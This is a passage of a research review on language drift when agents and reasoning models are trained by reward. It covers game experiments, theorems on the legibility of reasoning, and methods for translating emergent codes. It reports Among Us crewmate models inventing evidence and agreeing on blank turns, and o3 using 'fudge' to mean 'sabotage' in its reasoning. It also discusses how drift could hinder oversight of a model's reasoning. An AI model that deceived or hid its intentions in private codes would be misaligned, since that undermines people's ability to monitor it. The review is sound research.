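To test the idea on neural networks, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, the strategy game in which the receiver had come to confuse swordmen with spearmen. The 76,045 human instructions came from 5,392 games in which one person wrote orders and another carried them out. The sender again chose only among the 500 most common instructions.

The researchers made new tasks by changing how much damage each type of unit does to the others. In one variant, swordmen fight with the strengths that dragons have under the original rules. Each variant had its own sender, which started as a copy of the same pretrained sender, and all the variants shared one receiver. Training lasted 15,000 games on each version, or 45,000 in a longer run. The table shows how often each pair beat the computer opponents.

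| Rules | Before reward training | One task | Three tasks | One task, longer run | Three tasks, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3% | 65.7% | 76.5% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| Variant G | 11.6% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Variant H | 26.2% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 91.4% | 83.5% |
| Variant J | 14.6% | 87.2% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

Training on three tasks usually gave a higher win rate than training on one for the same number of games per task, but the receiver with three tasks played three times as many games in total. When the total was equal, with a longer run on one task and a shorter run on three, the single-task pair won more often under three of the four sets of rules. The shared receiver, however, learned to play three versions of the game.

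The first test of drift paired each receiver with senders it had not trained with. One sender had learned only from the human orders, and the others had learned to win under rules that neither receiver had practised. Every figure in the next table comes from 2,000 games, and the last two columns each represent 45,000 training games.

| Unfamiliar sender | One task, 15,000 games | One task, longer run | Three tasks, 15,000 games each |
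|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders only, original rules | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained for variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained for variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained for variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The win rate depends on both how well the receiver follows orders and how well it fights. On the variants, a receiver that has practised under several sets of rules may simply adapt better, so the comparison under the original rules is cleaner. There, the single-task receiver with the longer run won 86.9% of games with its own sender and 59.2% with the sender trained on human orders, a drop of 28 points. The three-task receiver dropped only 16 points, from 76.5% to 60.7%. It won less often with its own sender but did no worse with the other one, as one would expect if it had adapted less to its partner's habits.

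In the second test, Jacob and colleagues told the receivers to build a named unit and counted how often they built each type. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all the named units, came to 2.98 for the single-task receiver and 1.98 for the three-task receiver. If the sum covers the five fighting units and the peasant, the single-task receiver built the wrong unit about half the time and the three-task receiver about a third of the time. Neither receiver was close to treating the orders as literal English. There is no matching figure for the receiver before reward training, so some of these errors may come from the human players, who also didn't always build what they were told to.

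Sharing a receiver across tasks discourages language drift only if different misreadings help in different tasks. For example, building a spearman when the order says swordman wins extra games under the original rules, but probably not in a task where swordmen are as strong as dragons.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published experiment on whether communities or shared receivers reduce drift in a language model from 2025 or 2026. All the experiments above used small networks. The MiniRTS sender and receiver, for example, have 2.8 and 2.4 million parameters. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which discusses drift in language models trained for cooperative games, suggests training only a small set of added parameters, freezing some layers, or penalising divergence. None of these methods changes the model's partners or tasks.

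Fixed partners are closer to current practice. Vaduguru and colleagues kept the simulated listener fixed when they trained Gemma-3, but they did not compare this with a listener that learns, so it is unknown how much fixing the listener limited drift in the model's English.

Sullivan and Koller trained language models without partners, but one of their results is relevant to communities of agents. They ran the same training five times from the same starting model and had the runs read each other's reasoning. For two of their three small models, Llama and Gemma, runs rewarded for correct answers understood each other less well than runs trained on human examples did, which suggests that each had drifted differently. A private code would be hard to maintain in a model that had to be understood by several such runs. For the third model, Qwen, the rewarded runs understood each other better, so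 using them as partners would do less to discourage a code they happened to share.

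## Do large language models drift when they are trained by reward?

Most of the drift described so far happened in small networks that started with poor English. Large language models start reward fine-tuning with much better English, but a reward for success still doesn't depend on the wording of a message. Between 2024 and 2026 several groups trained such models in conversation games, often with a KL penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model. Few of them measured how the language changed, so much of the evidence comes from their accounts of failed runs.

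### Games with hidden roles

For *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) built a text version of the online game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter. The players move between rooms on a grid, and the imposter kills crewmates. When somebody reports a body, each player speaks twice, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing their tasks. The players ran on RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

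Crewmates received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus rewards for completing tasks. The researchers also rewarded each message for raising the probability that the living crewmates would vote for the true imposter, and trained the crewmates to predict the imposter from the discussion. With both additions, the crewmates won about twice as often as with the game reward alone. But the message reward depends only on how other models react, so the crewmates could earn it as easily with a private code as with English.

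A KL penalty towards the original RWKV was meant to keep the discussions in English. When its weight was too low, every reward-trained model began producing random tokens instead of natural language after a few iterations, and stopped improving at Among Us. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, the drifted English still carried enough information for the German translations to improve, so the Among Us failure looks more like a breakdown than a new code.

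Another problem arose when all the crewmates learned at the same time. In some runs they learned to send only line breaks on their turns, so the imposter was the only one talking and everybody voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way in the first round of training, though an imposter who knew the convention could have stayed silent too. A KL penalty is a weak defence here because silence adds little to it. If the pretrained model opened its turn with a line break 5% of the time, a crewmate that always did so would incur a penalty of log 20, about 3, once per turn, whereas a string of random tokens is penalised at almost every token. The researchers solved the problem by freezing one crewmate.

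The models also began to use action tokens in conversation. They produced these tokens to make moves in the game, and rewards for good moves made the tokens more probable everywhere, including in discussions. Training the models to also predict the game's next observation was the best remedy the researchers found.

Sarkar and colleagues describe these failures in words and give no drift score. They report that the final crewmates accuse suspects directly and cite evidence, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". The crewmates invent some of the evidence, which is dishonest but isn't drift, because an invented sighting only persuades listeners who take the words literally.

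He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, measured some properties of the messages. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three games in which a majority has to identify hidden opponents. In one of them, Undercover, four players share a secret word and two hold a related one (for example, "vacuum cleaner" and "lawn mower"). Each player describes their own word without naming it, and the group votes one player out.

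The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. It then learned from wins and losses alone, with a KL penalty of weight 0.02 for diverging from the imitation-trained version. In the main arrangement, the learning model filled one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, played the other team.

The researchers also tried self-play, with one learning model in every seat. For the first 40 updates it did about as well as the single-seat model, winning 68.6% of games against Gemma compared with 68.1%. Near update 90 it collapsed, and its messages ran on until they hit the length limit. Restarting the run did not help. All twelve single-seat runs finished without a collapse. This difference fits the older findings on frozen partners, but He and colleagues did not investigate the cause or publish the language measures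 below for the self-play run.

| Single-seat model | Before training | After imitation | After 180 reward updates | After 240 reward updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in the three training games | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| Wins in three other games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Incoherent speeches | 17% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Near-verbatim copies of earlier speeches | 19% | 19% | 43% | 24% |
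| Believability, 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Imitation training made the model more coherent, but reward training then undid about half of that improvement. Copying peaked at 52% after 120 updates. Players on the majority side repeated their teammates' speeches to line up votes, and hidden players repeated their opponents' speeches to blend in. No people read the messages; a program counted the copies, and two other language models judged coherence and believability.

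A copied speech is good English, so a fluency score would not detect the copying. But a person who hears the same speech for the third time learns little about what the speaker knows, while the other models may treat it as a promise to vote the same way. This is close to pragmatic drift, although only a test with human players could confirm it. Copying declined with longer training, but other faults appeared. In a game outside the training set, one hidden player said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own clue as the secret word.

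The hidden players had also specialised in beating their opponent. Between imitation and update 180, their win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4%, but it stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which they had not played before. The majority side improved by about 16 points against both.

### Word games and negotiation

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used a two-player game called Adversarial Taboo to improve reasoning in LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realising. The defender tries to guess the word first. Copies of the same model play both sides, and a program decides the winner by looking for the word.

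Several safeguards protected the models' language. The models first learned to imitate GPT-4 playing the game with 30,000 different words, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. In self-play, a second penalty limited how far they moved from the copy that had generated the games. Throughout, they also trained on general instructions and answers, at half weight. The researchers trained only on the winning side's messages because including bad moves made training unstable and could damage the models' general language ability. They stopped after three rounds. Because the second penalty was measured from a newer copy each round, the short training and the general practice probably did more than that penalty to limit the total drift.

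Cheng and colleagues checked general language ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. LLaMA's score rose from 45.8 to 47.1, and Baichuan's fell from 59.0 to 57.8, but multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of wording. The models' win rate against GPT-4, which had not trained with them, also rose from round to round. That suggests their messages still worked on an outsider, but a defender can avoid saying the secret word by answering vaguely, so winning doesn't prove that a model's English is clear. Both players also came to communicate less per game, and nobody tested whether the shorter messages were more skilful or merely more private.

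Taboo may discourage private codes because a code helps players who share a goal, and in Taboo one player's gain is the other's loss. Cooperative games lack this protection, which may be why the crewmates in Among Us found a convention so quickly.

Researchers have also returned to negotiation, the task that first made drift widely known, with larger models. According to He and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a separate Qwen3-4B model in each of six domains, including price bargaining and meeting scheduling. Skills reportedly carried over best between domains with similar patterns of interaction, but this finding does not show whether the models kept bargaining in ordinary English.

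Discussions of the risk still rely on the older experiments. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that when agents are trained together, training also optimises their messages, and it cites Lee and colleagues' translation game as evidence that agents can drift from natural language. It adds that a shared code can change the networks internally, because communicating agents develop stronger representations of the attributes that their code distinguishes.

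### Certifying the words two agents share

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing whether agents use each word the same way before they rely on it. In the paper's example, one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent means any concern at all and the second takes it to mean only severe ones, both will believe that they are applying the same policy.

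The procedure shows both agents the same events and asks each whether a term applies. The agents can answer yes, no or neutral, and a public record stores the answers so that others can check them. If the agents contradicted each other on *c* of the *k* events where both gave a definite answer, an upper limit on their true rate of contradiction is

$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c\,(1 - c/k) + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

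where *z* is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. The procedure certifies the term if *u* is below a chosen threshold and the agents gave definite answers often enough. With a threshold of 6%, even a term with no contradictions needs at least 43 such events. For decisions that matter, the agents then use only certified terms.

To test this on language models, the researchers made two copies of Qwen2.5-3B and trained each on 150 content-moderation examples labelled under a different policy. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" were certified. On 50 new events, the two models disagreed 5.3% of the time when using all six terms and 2.6% when using only the certified two. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% represents at most two contradictions, and one more would have changed the result considerably. Keeping only the certified terms also removed "harmful", "misleading",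 "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator would need.

In simulations with six colour words, disagreement on certified terms stayed near 2% whether the agents' meanings differed a little or a lot. The built-in noise alone would produce about that much, since each answer had a 1% chance of flipping. When the agents' meanings were random, the procedure certified no terms in 95 of 100 runs. When one agent's usage changed after certification, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% until a new round of tests removed the changed word.

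Schoenegger and colleagues used different labels, not self-play or a task reward, to make their models diverge. Their method tests whether agents agree with each other, so it would miss drift that both agents share after self-play. For example, it would not flag "punk" if both agents used it for "child". Detecting such drift would require comparing an agent with a person or a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The method also tests single terms, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk".

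### Reasoning text with a reward only for the answer

A model can develop private meanings for words without a partner. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a finding by Schoen and colleagues (2025) that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, consistently used words such as "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in the text it wrote before answering.

Such a model receives a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *z* and then gives an answer *y*. In the training that Sullivan and Koller analyse, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The model is both sender and receiver, since it reads its own reasoning as it writes the answer. The expected reward is

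$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The sum covers every possible reasoning text, and each text contributes only through the answer that follows it. As with two agents, the model is not penalized for changing what words mean if it uses the same new meanings when it produces the answer.

Their measure of drift, LD(π), is the KL divergence from what people would write to what the model writes, reasoning and answer together. They define a reward run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls, and a supervised run as any sequence in which the loss on the distribution behind the human examples never rises. The first two theorems compare how far the last model π*ₙ* of such a run can drift:

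$$\sup_{\text{reward runs}} \text{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty \qquad\qquad \sup_{\text{supervised runs}} \text{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma < \infty$$

Here "sup" means the least upper bound on drift over all runs from the same starting model. Drift has no upper bound under reward training, but under supervised training it is at most a fixed number γ.

The third theorem is about the best reward a model can earn while its drift stays within a given amount. For every amount ε, there is a larger amount δ with

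$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} \mathcal{R}(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

However much drift a developer allows, allowing enough more would make a higher reward possible.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem shows that drift can be unbounded, but not that extreme drift is likely. Its proof mixes the starting model with one whose reasoning is as unlike human writing as possible. If the mixture keeps a share 1/(*n* + 1) of the starting model, its drift exceeds the starting model's by about log(*n* + 1). Ten extra units of drift therefore require a mixture that reasons normally in only about one response out of 22,000. Actual training would be unlikely to find such a mixture, because a policy gradient reinforces texts that the model samples, and a model pretrained on human writing almost never samples the least human-like text.

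The cap on supervised drift is also a weak guarantee. The formula for γ includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of the probability that people would write a text to its probability in the training data. If each token of some 256-token text were twice as likely in human writing as in the training data, that ratio would be at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A cap that large rules out little besides infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run can drift further than a reward run on the same task. The theorem also assumes that the loss doesn't rise on the whole distribution the examples were drawn from, but a model that memorises a small dataset can get worse on other text from that distribution.

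The proof of the third theorem uses a perfect model, which always gives the most probable correct answer. It never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, so its divergence from people is infinite. Any model with finite drift earns less reward than the perfect one, so mixing in a little of the perfect model raises its reward. If the original model was already the best within its drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

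This argument does not require the reasoning to change. Sullivan and Koller recognise this, and reply that a model has also drifted if its answers change while its reasoning stays the same. They argue that ordinary human reasoning leads to the wrong answer on problems people usually get wrong, so a model that writes such reasoning and then gives the right answer must be reading the text in a new way.

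But people who usually fail sometimes succeed, and a model can learn to write what they write when they do. Suppose people solve a problem with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*. If the model's correct solutions read like people's correct solutions, and its mistakes like people's mistakes, its drift is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the least drift that any model with accuracy *q* can have on that problem.

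| People solve the problem | Least drift at 90% accuracy | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 20% of the time | 1.36 | 3.19 | 5.03 |
| 1% of the time | 2.22 | 4.50 | 6.78 |

These amounts are totals for the whole response. The Facebook negotiators' perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which corresponds to about 0.07 of extra divergence per word, or 6.9 over a hundred words. A model could thus go from human-level performance to near-perfect accuracy on these problems while drifting less than those negotiators, whose language was still readable, and while writing only sentences that a person would write.

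The theorem is more troubling for problems that almost nobody solves, because there is little successful human reasoning to learn from. A model would need new ideas, but these can be expressed in ordinary sentences, as they are in mathematics. The theorem doesn't separate new content from new wording, so it can't establish that readable reasoning has to lower reward. Sullivan and Koller plan to test the theorem experimentally but have not yet done so.

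### Three small models and school mathematics

Their experiment addresses the narrower question of whether reward training makes reasoning harder to follow than supervised training does. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems with written solutions, and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three were base models, which have learned only to continue text. School problems are hard for models this weak, so GSM8K could stand in for tasks at the limit of what larger models can do.

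Sullivan and Koller trained each model by reward with DAPO, the recipe without a KL penalty, and separately by supervised training on the written solutions. They repeated each kind of training with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. Other language models then tried to predict each model's answer from the first part of its reasoning, without seeing the question.

At each cut-off point, the researchers subtracted the readers' success with the supervised models from their success with the reward-trained models, then summarised the differences as an area. Negative numbers mean the reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow. Because one kind of training often produced more accurate models than the other, they repeated the comparison with versions of similar accuracy.

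| Model | Correct after reward training | Correct after supervised training | Area, best versions | Area, similar accuracy | Area when runs read each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. Before training, the base models went on to invent further questions after answering, and the program graded only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, and its first answer was right in another 41% of cases, so most of its improvement required only learning to stop. Llama and Gemma solved only 8% and 3% of the problems even when first answers counted, so they had to learn new ways of reasoning. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that learning to reason in new ways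 also brings new ways of using language.

This predicts little drift on easy tasks and more on hard ones, up to a point. GRPO-style training learns by comparing several answers to the same question. If Gemma had a 1% chance of solving each problem, more than half of all groups of 64 answers would contain no correct one, and Gemma would learn nothing from them. Sullivan and Koller attribute Gemma's smaller drift, compared with Llama's, to this kind of sparse signal.

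With only three models, other explanations are possible. Qwen was much the best at the task, and correct reasoning is easier to follow than muddled reasoning. Matching the accuracy of the two versions controls for this within each model but not between models. The readers may also have favoured the supervised style. Sullivan and Koller trained only base models to avoid any that had seen GSM8K in later training, but their readers were instruction-tuned models, and they could not rule out that these had seen it. Finally, a model that leaves its last calculation to the end gives a reader less information at the 90% mark than one that finishes early and restates the result, even if both write perfect English.

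The size of the effect is also uncertain, because it depends on how the axis is scaled. If the axis runs from 0 to 0.9, an area of −0.24 means an average gap of 27 percentage points. But Qwen's area of 0.56 would then mean an average gap of 62 points, which is implausible when early fragments reveal almost nothing. If each tenth of the text counts as one step, the average gaps are about 3 and 6 points, which seems more likely.

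The sample texts show mild drift. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and repeated the mistake before correctly concluding that the grooming cost $70. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what "the cost of the dog" refers to. In another problem, one person has two fewer jewels than someone who has 25, and the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The answer of 23 is right, but the model used the minus sign for the difference between the numbers regardless of their order. Much of the rest is only wordy, with many sentences of the form "The number of … is …". A person could follow most of it, though no people took part in the test.

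The models' answers depended on the reasoning they wrote. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text it had written for another problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every case, by an average of 0.69 in one reward-trained Llama run. The odd wording was therefore part of the reasoning that led to the answer.

The last column of the table is the basis for the claim that separate runs drifted apart. It isn't surprising that five supervised runs can read each other's text, since they all imitate the same written solutions, while reward-trained runs have no shared examples to imitate. Qwen's positive figure would be expected if its runs had all kept the base model's reasoning style. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma may simply be worse readers, so the result would be stronger if each run had also read its own unfinished text for comparison. If the result holds for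 larger models, people who check a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions could not rely on a second model with the same training to explain it.

### Larger models

Sullivan and Koller themselves cite evidence against widespread drift. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so a model would keep familiar wording wherever that wording earns the reward. This is compatible with the first theorem, because a tendency to stay close to the base model doesn't limit how far training can move it. It also fits the Qwen result. The disagreement is about tasks where staying close isn't enough to earn the reward.

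Larger models have produced stranger text than the three small ones. Sullivan and Koller of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." They also report that Jose (2025) found illegible passages in the reasoning of several advanced models, and that removing the passages made the models perform considerably worse, so text that people can't read may still be useful to the model. These observations don't show what caused the strange text, because nobody compared the same models with and without a reward for answers alone.

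DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closer to a test of the trade-off between readability and reward. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller take this as support for their third theorem, but it is only one penalty in one model. A penalty can also lower performance by making training harder, even if an equally good solution in plain English exists. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that mixing languages counts as drift under their definition, since bilingual people do it too.

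## What does drift show about human word meanings and codes that only serve a task?

A sender that writes "punk" for "child" still separates children from everything else, and only the word for them has changed. When a sender writes "Mike has a hat" for the darker of two pictures, the words keep their English meanings, but the sentence now also indicates brightness, which no English speaker would use it for.

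Any code divides situations into groups and attaches a message to each group. Drift can change the messages, the groups or both. If only a message changes, a dictionary entry is enough for a person to learn that "punk" means "child". A changed group needs a description of what belongs to it, and English may not have a short one. Drift scores such as BLEU don't distinguish the two kinds of change well.

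### Four objects and one distinction

An invented game shows how a task reward affects the two kinds of change. The sender sees a red apple, a green pear, a red cup or a green plate, each equally often, and has the four words "apple", "pear", "cup" and "plate". The receiver puts the object in the fridge or the cupboard, and the pair earns 1 point for putting food in the fridge or a dish in the cupboard.

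There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to give each object one of the four words. The pair can earn the full reward with the 84 that never use one word for both a food and a dish. In 24 of the 84, every object has its own word. One of these is English, and the other 23 are English with the words reassigned. The remaining 60 merge the two foods, the two dishes or both, and 12 of them use only two words.

Merging four words into two cuts the information in a message from two bits to one. A person with the right dictionary can recover everything the sender meant after a relabelling, but not after a merger. If the sender uses "apple" for both fruits, the message doesn't show which one it saw, and a person who has to name the fruit will be right half the time.

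When a pair of agents starts with English, the game neither rewards nor penalizes merging words. If the sender happens to write "apple" for a few pears, the receiver still opens the fridge and the reward stays the same, so "pear" can fall out of use.

Suppose the receiver sometimes has to sort the objects by colour instead, and the sender doesn't know which task the receiver has. Only the 24 codes with four separate words now earn the full reward in both tasks. But if both agents know the task, two words are still enough, because "apple" can mean food in one task and red in the other. Extra tasks therefore preserve a distinction when the sender can't tell what the receiver will do with the message.

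They do not select the English labels, since 23 of the 24 surviving codes are not English. Likewise, in Jacob and colleagues' game with two tasks, sharing the receiver only affects which of two equally good codes the agents reach. To favour the English labels, training needs an outside source that already uses them, such as human examples or a partner that doesn't change.

### Many uses, many speakers and new learners

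Human speakers are usually like the sender that doesn't know the task. Somebody who writes "apple" on a label can't know whether the reader wants to eat it, weigh it or avoid an allergy. This probably helps keep the meanings of words from shrinking to what one use requires. Speakers also can't choose all their listeners, so a person who starts saying "punk" for "child" will meet many people who haven't made the change.

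Human word meanings change. Old English *deor*, the ancestor of "deer", meant any animal, and its meaning later narrowed. Linguists call such changes semantic drift, which includes general words becoming specific and words for parts coming to mean wholes. But Jacob and colleagues, citing Karjus and colleagues (2020), describe human word meanings as remarkably stable compared with the fast-changing tasks people use them for. They also cite findings that words are less likely to disappear in larger populations and when people use them more often. This evidence led them to experiment with several senders and tasks. It covers whole communities over long periods and is mostly about words being lost, so it supports the idea behind those experiments only by analogy.

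In *Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020), Karjus, Blythe and colleagues studied words with similar meanings in historical texts. One word was more likely to replace another when the importance of their topic stayed constant, and both were more likely to survive when people were talking about the topic more. The pair of agents that loses "pear" because it only needs to know about the fridge is an extreme case of the same effect, though this comparison is an inference.

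Human words also have to pass to children, who hear each one in a limited number of situations. Kirby's work on iterated learning suggests that this favours regular languages. Two networks can adjust to each other over hundreds of thousands of rounds, so they can maintain a category whose boundary no child would guess from a few examples.

None of this means that human words are inefficient while task codes are efficient. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, treated a colour vocabulary as a compromise between being simple and being informative:

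$$\min_{q(w \mid m)} \; I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

Here *M* is the colour a speaker has in mind, *W* is the word, and *U* is the colour the listener has to reconstruct. The first term measures how finely the vocabulary divides up colours, and finer vocabularies take more effort to use. The second measures how much a word tells the listener, and β sets how much weight this gets. A language with three colour words and a language with eleven can both be optimal, for different values of β. In naming data from English and the 110 languages of the World Color Survey, the vocabularies were close to the theoretical limit, and different values of β accounted for much of the difference between languages.

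Communicative pressure can therefore produce human-like categories when it covers the whole range of things people talk about. The two-word code for the fridge is also an efficient compromise, but for listeners who need only one distinction. The colour model's measure of similarity between colours comes from human perception, though, so it doesn't show that agents with different eyes or needs would divide colours the same way.

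### People also make private codes

People form private conventions too. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, had pairs of people match pictures of everyday objects. When a set contained several shoes, speakers had to use a specific term like "the loafer". When the same pair later saw a set with only one shoe, "the shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept saying "loafer". They did this more with their partner from the earlier rounds than with a new one.

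A person who forms a private convention with one partner drops it when the partner changes, and still knows the common language. In self-play, the update that teaches a sender a private convention changes the same parameters it uses with everybody, so the sender also uses the convention with the next partner, who doesn't know it. This may explain the difference between drift and human habit better than privacy itself does. Vaduguru and colleagues' Gemma-3 is closer to the human case, since its shortened descriptions depend on the earlier rounds of the same game.

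### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which bears on whether trained agents will form categories that people can name. It starts from the claim that most systems have a short summary containing nearly all the information relevant to things far away from them. For example, the temperature and pressure of the gas in a tank matter to things outside it, but the exact positions of the molecules hardly do. The hypothesis adds that human concepts mostly correspond to such summaries, and that a wide range of minds, including neural networks, will learn roughly the same ones if they learn about the same world.

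If this is right, people should recognise most of the groups in a drifted code, and the main problem would be to find out which message goes with which group. If it's wrong, agents may settle on groups that people have no words for. The drift experiments were not designed to test the hypothesis, so we can only infer how they bear on it.

Relabelling doesn't affect the hypothesis, which is about concepts, not their names. The category of children survived when "punk" replaced "child", but that is at most mild support. The receiver was rewarded for matching German sentences that people had written, and those sentences mentioned children, so the reward could be why the category survived.

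Merging doesn't count against the hypothesis either. A pair that uses one word for apples and pears has a coarser category that is still easy to name, "fruit". The sender may also still distinguish the two fruits internally, because its messages show only the distinctions that are useful in the game.

New categories could bear on the hypothesis, but only if they are hard to translate into English. Brightness is easy to translate, as in "the darker picture." In the experiment where agents chose among human captions, nobody established which cue the listener had learned to use, so we don't know whether it had a simple name. A harder case would be a message that the receiver acts on reliably across many tasks in a varied world, even though no English description of reasonable length predicts when the sender will use it. The length must be limited because English can describe any group of pictures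 by listing them.

If separately trained agents all formed the same unnameable category, that would contradict the claim that human concepts are the natural ones but support the claim that different minds converge. If each agent formed a different one, that would contradict both claims. The most favourable result for the hypothesis would be that agents with different architectures, and no training on human labels, all formed the same categories and that English already had names for them.

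### Translating messages by the beliefs they cause

Such tests need a way to decide what an agent's message means. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied agents that began with no language and exchanged lists of 64 numbers, which the paper calls "neuralese". In one game, two cars had to cross an intersection in fog without seeing each other. The numbers alone didn't show whether the agents were reporting their coordinates or announcing when they entered the intersection.

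An obvious method is to pick the phrase that people most often say in the situations where the agent sends the message. This favours phrases that people say all the time, such as "not sure", whether or not they are informative. Andreas and colleagues instead count a message and a phrase as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. If *x*ₐ is what the speaker sees, *x*_b what the listener sees and *z* the message, the listener's belief *B* and the mismatch *q* between two messages are

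$$B(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \qquad q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(B(z, X_b)\,\|\,B(z', X_b)\big)\big]$$

The expectation covers situations in which both messages are likely. To translate a message, the program computes *q* for every phrase in a list of common human phrases and picks the one with the lowest *q*.

The paper illustrates the choice with two languages. One has a name for each of three shapes, including "hexagon", and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A translator that aimed to preserve beliefs would translate "hexagon" as "many". But suppose the listener only has to pull a lever marked large or small, and "few" happens to make it pull the right one. A translator that aimed for success would then say "few", which is false. Training on the task reward can also push a sender to use a word that works but has the wrong meaning, as when a general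 who wants spearmen learns to order swordmen.

The measure *q* can also show how badly a language lacks a category. If "many" covers the hexagon and one other equally common shape, the mismatch between "hexagon" and "many" is log 2, or about 0.69, while the mismatch between "hexagon" and "few" is infinite. Resistance to translation would show up as a large mismatch with every available phrase. The program always returns its best phrase, even when the mismatch is large, so someone has to check the value.

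Andreas and colleagues prove that if the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most *D*, a listener who acts on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) in reward compared with one who knows the original code. This bound is useful for close translations, since a mismatch of 0.01 limits the loss to about 0.14. At a mismatch of 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1, which is already the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative for "hexagon" and "many".

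In two other games the agents had to identify one of two colours or one of two photographs of birds. The listener for the English translations was a simple model of a person, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving. The scores for colours and birds come from Andreas and colleagues' slides on the work. Each score is the share of rounds in which the listener identified which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would give 0.50.

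| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, own code | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| English to model of a person | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model of a person, most frequent phrase | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to model of a person, matched belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| English to agent, matched belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

For colours, the translated agent did slightly better than human English, and the paper suggests that the agents had found a more effective strategy than people's. One message was translated as "olive", "puke" or "pea", so at least some of the colour code had close English counterparts. The driving code scored much lower, at 0.57. When agents drove with a recorded human player through a translator, they completed 67% of games with either translation method and 64% with random translations.

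Part of the gap between 1.00 and 0.86 comes from the experiment's setup rather than from what English can't express. The translator could use only single common words for colours and the 50 most frequent two-word phrases for birds, and the model of a person made mistakes even with real English. Nobody tested the translations on people.

### Translating without situations in common

Andreas and colleagues could link the two languages because they knew which situation each message came from. Without this information, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, gave a translation program unpaired sets of agents' messages and English captions. They call this the first attempt to translate such a code without paired examples. They count Andreas and colleagues among those who used pairs, although Andreas and colleagues say they had none.

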